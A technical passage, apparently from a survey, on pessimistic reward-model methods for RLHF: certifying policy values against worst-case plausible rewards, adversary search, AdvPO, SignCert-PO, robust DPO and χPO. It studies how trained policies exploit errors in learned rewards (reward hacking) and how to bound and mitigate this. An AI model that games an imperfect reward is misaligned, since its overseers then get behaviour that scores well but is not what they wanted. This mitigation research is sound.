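### Bracketing the pessimistic value

The lowest value that any search within the confidence set R has found for π̂ is an upper bound on V(π̂), written V_high. A certificate supplies a lower bound, V_low. The inner gap then satisfies

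Ṽ(π̂) − V_high ≤ ε(π̂) ≤ Ṽ(π̂) − V_low.

In the two-policy example, the adversary that covered 40% of the width returned policy B with a value of 1.00. Suppose a longer search covers 90% of the width and finds a plausible reward that gives B a value of −0.25. The exact penalized minimum at β = 1 gives a certificate of −0.56, so B's inner gap is between 1.25 and 1.56 (the true gap is 1.50). The developer now knows that B is at most 0.56 worse than the reference and that at least one plausible reward makes it 0.25 worse, which may be reason enough not to deploy it.

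A loose certificate can also make the bracket too wide to help, even when the search is adequate. For policy A, the same adversary reported 0.92, and a search that covers 90% of the width finds 0.82. With β = 1 the certificate is only −0.01, so A's gap could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.93, and the developer can't rule out that A is slightly worse than the reference. With β = 0.2 the certificate rises to 0.75, which narrows the range to 0.10–0.17.

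A certified lower bound on V(π̂) is hard to compute when the rewards are neural networks. By weak duality, the exact penalized minimum is such a bound, but computing it requires finding a global minimum over networks. It is easier to minimize over a larger set that contains R and has a formula for its minimum, which cannot exceed V(π̂). The crudest such set contains every reward function with values in a known range. If that range has width 5 and the total variation distance between π̂ and the reference policy is 0.1, π̂ can score at most 0.5 below the reference under any reward in the set. For long responses, the distance is often close to 1, so the bound is close to −5 and useless.

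Sampling adds some error to both V_high and the certificate. The search lowers the policy's average reward partly by fitting quirks of the responses it trains on, so the average on those responses can fall below V(π̂). The developer should therefore evaluate the reward on new responses. With a reward range of 5 and 10,000 new responses from each of the two policies, Hoeffding's inequality adds about 0.09 to V_high at 95% confidence. The certificate is a minimum over many rewards, so sampling error lowers it on average, which is the safe direction.

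### Searching again with the policy frozen

To get a good upper bound, the developer can freeze π̂ and train a new adversary to lower π̂'s value relative to the reference while keeping the adversary's misfit within ζ. The developer should repeat this from several starting points, such as the fitted reward, reward models trained with other seeds, and random weights. V_high is the lowest value among the rewards that pass the misfit check. If V_high is below the value computed in training, the inner gap is at least the difference between them.

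Fresh starts matter because the policy trained against one particular adversary and may have settled on responses where that adversary was weak. The policy no longer changes during the test, so the developer can save compute by generating its responses once and reusing them. Most of the time goes to training the rewards. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) needed about one day to train a reward model and two days to train a policy with PPO. At those rates, training five adversaries from scratch would take more than twice as long as training the policy. Adversaries that start from the fitted reward should need much less time.

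A worse reward may exist even if no start finds one. In the earlier example of a reward model with an inactive length penalty, the penalty began at length b and the policy's responses had length 5. No number of starts with b above 5 will find the drop of 20. If the starting values of b are spread evenly between 4 and 14, each start has a 10% chance of falling below 5, and ten starts all miss with probability 35%. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine published defences for image classifiers had looked secure because they deprived attacks of useful gradients. Stronger attacks broke six of the seven completely.

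A developer can at least detect a very weak search. If the developer freezes all but the last layer of the reward model, the problem is convex, as in PbPO, and a standard solver can find the worst plausible reward to any precision. That reward is also in R, so a search over the whole network should reach a value at least as low. If it ends at a higher value, it has stopped too early. Passing this check is weaker evidence that the search worked, because the whole network may allow much lower values than its last layer does.

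When the test finds a worse reward, the developer can train against it. *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles* (Mutapcic and Boyd, 2009) describes a method that alternates between optimization and worst-case search. Applied to policies, the method would keep a list of the rewards found so far, choose the policy whose lowest value over the list is highest, search for a reward that gives this policy an even lower value, and add that reward to the list. With an exact search, the method converges to a robust optimum.

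Keeping the old rewards avoids the cycling that can occur when the policy and the adversary train in turns. In the example with long and short answers, once the list contains q = 1 and q = −1, the best choice is to write half long and half short answers, and the method returns that single policy without averaging. However, the method must store the rewards and repeatedly optimize against a growing list. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan point out that the proven limit on the number of rounds is exponential in the dimension of the solution, although Mutapcic and Boyd's computational results were impressive. Mutapcic and Boyd acknowledge that an approximate search also adds its own error to the result.

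### Subtracting a known tolerance

If the search is guaranteed to come within t of the minimum, then Ṽ(π) − t is a guaranteed lower bound on that minimum. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan give a stopping rule for Mutapcic and Boyd's method that requires the violation found plus t to be no more than the total violation allowed.

Suppose a developer wants to promise that π̂ is at most 0.2 worse than the reference. If the search comes within 0.1 of the minimum, the policy passes only if the lowest value found is at least −0.1. If the search comes within 0.02, a policy whose lowest value found is −0.18 also passes. A rougher search takes less compute but rejects more acceptable policies.

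Subtracting the same tolerance from every trained policy's reported value corrects the values but not their ranking. The adversary that covers 40% of the width has a gap of 1.5 at B, so a tolerance that holds for both policies must be at least 1.5. Subtracting 1.5 gives −0.58 for A and −0.50 for B. Both are below the reference's known value of zero, so the developer keeps the reference and gives up A's guaranteed improvement of 0.8. With a separate tolerance for each policy, the developer would subtract 0.12 from A's value and 1.5 from B's, get 0.80 and −0.50, and choose A.

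For linear rewards, the developer can often compute a tolerance. If the penalized loss has curvature of at least μ in every direction, a point where its gradient has length G is at most G²/(2μ) above the minimum. With G = 0.01 and μ = 0.001, this bound is 0.05. Poor coverage lowers μ, so the search has to reach a smaller gradient to get the same tolerance. For neural rewards, a small gradient may only mean that the search is stuck away from the minimum, so the tolerance would be an assumption.

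### Enlarging the confidence set

For linear rewards, the developer can also compensate for a weak adversary by enlarging the set it searches. If the adversary always finds at least a share s of the width, multiplying the set's radius by 1/s ensures that the adversary subtracts at least the full original width. For s = 40%, the factor is 2.5.

| Share found for A | Share found for B | Radius | Computed value of A | Computed value of B | Returned policy |
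|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 1× | 0.92 | 1.00 | B |
| 40% | 40% | 2.5× | 0.80 | −0.50 | A |
| 90% | 5% | 1× | 0.82 | 1.88 | B |
| 90% | 5% | 2.5× | 0.55 | 1.69 | B |
| 90% | 5% | 20× | −2.60 | −0.50 | Reference |

If the adversary finds exactly 40% of the width for every policy, enlarging the radius by a factor of 2.5 reproduces the exact values. If the share varies, the developer has to know its lowest possible value. In the last three rows, the adversary finds 90% of A's width but only 5% of B's. A factor of 2.5 then leaves B far ahead, while a factor of 20 makes both estimates safe but penalizes A so heavily that the method returns the reference policy.

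Enlarging R also helps only if the adversary's search reaches the added rewards. A search that takes a fixed number of small steps and stops well inside R will stop at the same reward in a larger set. With a likelihood-based set, the slack ζ has to grow faster than the radius, because near the best fit the misfit rises with the square of the distance. A radius 2.5 times as large requires about 6.25 times the slack.

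### An ellipsoid over the last layer

Another way to remove the inner gap is to choose a set whose minimum has a formula. Zhang and colleagues do this for language models in a method called AdvPO. They freeze the trained reward model except for its last layer, treat the output φ of the remaining network as a fixed list of features, and let the adversary change only the last-layer weights θ. The minimum has the same form as for linear rewards:

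V(π) = x·θ̂ − b·√(xᵀM⁻¹x).

Here x is the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of a set of reference responses, and b is the radius. The matrix M is λI plus the sum of the outer products φφᵀ over both responses in every comparison. The developer can compute M⁻¹ once and reuse it throughout training.

This smaller set may now leave out the true reward. Zhang and colleagues derive their confidence interval for an infinitely wide network, and it contains a constant error term in addition to the one in the formula. They drop the constant because it doesn't affect comparisons of uncertainty between responses. But the error it bounds can differ between responses. If the constant is 0.2, the policy's reward could be 0.2 too high and the reference's 0.2 too low, so the reported value could be 0.4 above the true one.

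The choice of M is also a problem. In the earlier example from Zhu and colleagues, every comparison is between actions with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so the data give no information about the first weight. Their matrix, built from feature differences, gives a norm of 10 for x = (1, 0). With 10,000 such comparisons, AdvPO's norm is about 0.01, because the first feature counts as well covered in M. The proof bounds the error in θ as though each response's features were informative on their own, so AdvPO's ellipsoid can exclude the true weights even if the reward is exactly linear.

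Zhang and colleagues also choose the radius by tuning rather than from the theorem. They try 1, 5, 10 and 15 for b² and keep the value that holds uncertainty stable late in training and gives the highest reward on validation prompts. They explain that the set may leave out the true reward if the radius is too small, and that training becomes overly pessimistic if it is too large. Because the radius is tuned, there is no stated probability that the set contains the true reward.

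In the AdvPO paper's experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, judges preferred AdvPO's answers to those of ordinary PPO on 75% of 100 summarization prompts and preferred PPO's on 18%. On 200 dialogue prompts, the figures were 31% and 20%, with ties in the rest. Part of the summarization result comes from the reference responses. Against a version of PPO that also used them, AdvPO won 55% and lost 39%, a lead of 16 points with a standard error of about 10.

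Developers can get some warning when a policy leaves the region where fixed features are reliable. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* measures each response's distance from the starting model's responses in the reward model's feature space. It flags responses so far away that they would occur less than 1% of the time if the features were normally distributed. If far more than 1% of a trained policy's responses are flagged, the developer has reason to doubt the features for those responses. A low share doesn't show that the set contains the true reward.

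### A ball around the last-layer weights

AdvPO needs the reward model's training data to build M, and developers who use someone else's reward model often don't have it. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid this by letting the last-layer weights move up to a distance b in any direction. Their method, SignCert-PO, samples several responses to each prompt. A response's advantage a_j is its reward minus the average reward in its group, and training makes responses with positive advantage more likely. The smallest change in the weights that can flip the sign of the advantage is

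Δ_j = |a_j| / |φ_j − φ̄|,

where φ̄ is the group's average feature vector. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − b/Δ_j, which gives exactly the value that the adversary would produce by pushing this advantage as far as it can towards the opposite sign.

For example, suppose b = 0.1 and a response has an advantage of 0.5. If its features are at a distance of 2 from the group average, Δ_j is 0.25 and the advantage shrinks to 0.3. If the distance is 10, Δ_j is 0.05 and the advantage becomes −0.5, so training makes the response less likely.

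This minimum is exact, but it solves a different problem, because each response has its own adversary, whereas V(π) evaluates all responses under one reward. The adversary also raises negative advantages. For example, an unusual response with a fitted advantage of −0.5 and a feature distance of 10 ends up with an advantage of +0.5, so training makes it more likely. This protects against wrongly suppressing a good response, but it is the opposite of pessimism about the policy's value.

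The corresponding max-min rule would use one shared change in the weights, which lowers a policy's relative value by b·|x|. Ono and colleagues derive a similar formula without the reference term, but reject it because its correction points in a single direction and can't separate reliable responses from unreliable ones. But the proof of the pessimism guarantee requires a shared reward, so SignCert-PO doesn't restore that guarantee even if the ball contains the true weights.

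It is also doubtful that the ball contains them. SignCert-PO sets b separately for each batch so that a chosen fraction of the responses, between 10% and 50%, have their advantages reversed. The ball therefore need not shrink with more preference data or grow with less. A ball also has the same radius in every direction, even when the data cover some directions better than others. If the ellipsoid extends a distance of 1 in one direction and 10 in another, a ball that covers it must have a radius of 10, which is ten times too large in the first direction.

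Ono and colleagues prove that, to first order, Δ_j is at least as large as the corresponding radius for changes to the whole network. A sign that looks safe when only the last layer can change may therefore flip after a smaller change to all the weights. In their tests, Δ_j had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the sign stayed the same under random changes to the whole model. Δ_j is evidently a useful guide to which responses are more fragile, but it can't certify that any of them is safe.

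SignCert-PO performs well in practice where the reward model is small. With a 1-billion-parameter policy on summarization, it won 60.0% of comparisons with human-written summaries, against 47.0% for Ono and colleagues' own implementation of AdvPO and 21.0% for training without an adversary. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy from another family, it won 66.0%, which is better than AdvPO's 58.1% but no better than the 66.9% without an adversary. SignCert-PO added almost nothing to the time per training step, while AdvPO took about 45% longer for the smaller policy. Ono and colleagues tuned every method by its win rate under the simulated true reward, which is unavailable in practice.

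### A separate interval for each response

With a separate interval for each response's reward, the worst case is even simpler. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, let the reward of response y to a prompt lie anywhere within κ(y) of its estimate r̂(y). The worst reward is r̂(y) − κ(y) for every response, whichever policy the developer evaluates. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy is

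π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp( (r̂(y) − κ(y)) / β ).

A developer can therefore take a policy trained with DPO and multiply each response's probability by exp(−κ(y)/β), then rescale, without training it again.

To compute κ, Ahmed and colleagues treat the responses to a prompt as points in a graph and the number of comparisons between two responses as the strength of the link between them. The interval is wide for responses with weak links to the rest. They prove that, once the rewards for each prompt are shifted to sum to zero, all the intervals contain the true rewards with high probability.

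However, separate intervals discard information about the differences between rewards. Suppose a labeller compares responses a and b 100 times, and b and c only once. Up to a common factor, κ is 0.34 for a, 0.33 for b and 0.67 for c. The intervals allow the estimated difference between a and b to be off by 0.67, while the ellipsoid they are derived from allows only 0.10. The uncertainty about c widens the intervals for a and b because the three rewards must sum to zero. The minimum over the intervals is still a valid lower bound, but it can be much lower than necessary.

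The theorem also requires a chain of comparisons that links all the responses to each prompt. Language-model data rarely meet this condition, since a typical prompt has two labelled responses and the policy can write many others. Applying the formula anyway would be dangerous, because a response that nobody has compared with anything gets κ = 0 and therefore no penalty, even though its reward is the least certain.

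In a small grid world with uneven comparisons, Ahmed and colleagues' method had a 6.9% higher return than DPO and 73% fewer constraint violations. Their language-model experiment replaces κ with a score based on how strongly the DPO model separates the preferred response from the rejected one. Preference accuracy stayed at 58%, so the experiment provides little evidence about the intervals.

### χPO: a penalty without an adversary

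The χPO method of Huang and colleagues needs no inner step, because its χ² penalty bounds how much any reward error can matter. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward on responses from the reference policy, and let C_π be the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the fitted reward can overrate π relative to the reference by at most

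e·√(C_π − 1) ≤ (β/2)·(C_π − 1) + e²/(2β).

The first term on the right is β times the χ² divergence of π from the reference. Subtracting both terms from the estimated value therefore gives a lower bound that holds for every reward within that error of the fit. With a fixed β, the bound is valid for every policy but tight at only one level of coverage. For example, with e = 0.1 and β = 0.05, it subtracts 0.2 for a policy with C_π = 5, which equals the left side. For C_π = 101 it subtracts 2.6, although 1.0 would be enough.

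Like DPO, χPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons. DPO treats β·log z as the reward implied by a policy, where z is the ratio π/π_ref for a response. χPO uses β·(z + log z), and the added z produces the χ² penalty, which limits how far the policy can move from the reference. If rewards span a range of 1 and β = 0.05, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about 500 million times as likely as the reference does. With χPO's penalty, the limit is on the order of 20 times.

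The guarantee replaces the exact inner minimum with other assumptions. The policy class must contain the best policy under the combined KL and χ² penalty, and the implied rewards of all policies in the class must stay within a known range W. With a suitable β, the shortfall is then at most of order

W·e^(2R)·√( C_c·log(|Π|/δ) / N ),

where R is the largest possible true reward, C_c is the comparator's value of C_π, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and e in the exponential is the usual mathematical constant. The exponential factor is about 7 for R = 1 but about 22,000 for R = 5.

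The theorem covers only the exact minimizer of χPO's non-convex loss. If training stops with the average loss δ′ above its minimum, the squared error e² can grow in proportion to δ′, and the policy's shortfall in proportion to √(C_c·δ′). Poor optimization therefore does less harm when the data cover the comparator well.

The best β depends on C_c, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data. A β proportional to 1/√N works for all comparators at once, but the bound then grows with C_c instead of √C_c, so it is five times larger when C_c = 25.

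On summarization, χPO was much less sensitive than DPO to β and the number of training epochs. With β = 0.005 and four epochs, χPO won 51.6% of comparisons, while DPO won 0.5%. With β = 0.05 and one epoch, the two were nearly equal, at 56.5% and 55.8%. Training for four epochs at β = 0.05 lowered χPO's win rate to 48.0% and DPO's to 38.0%, so χPO reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.
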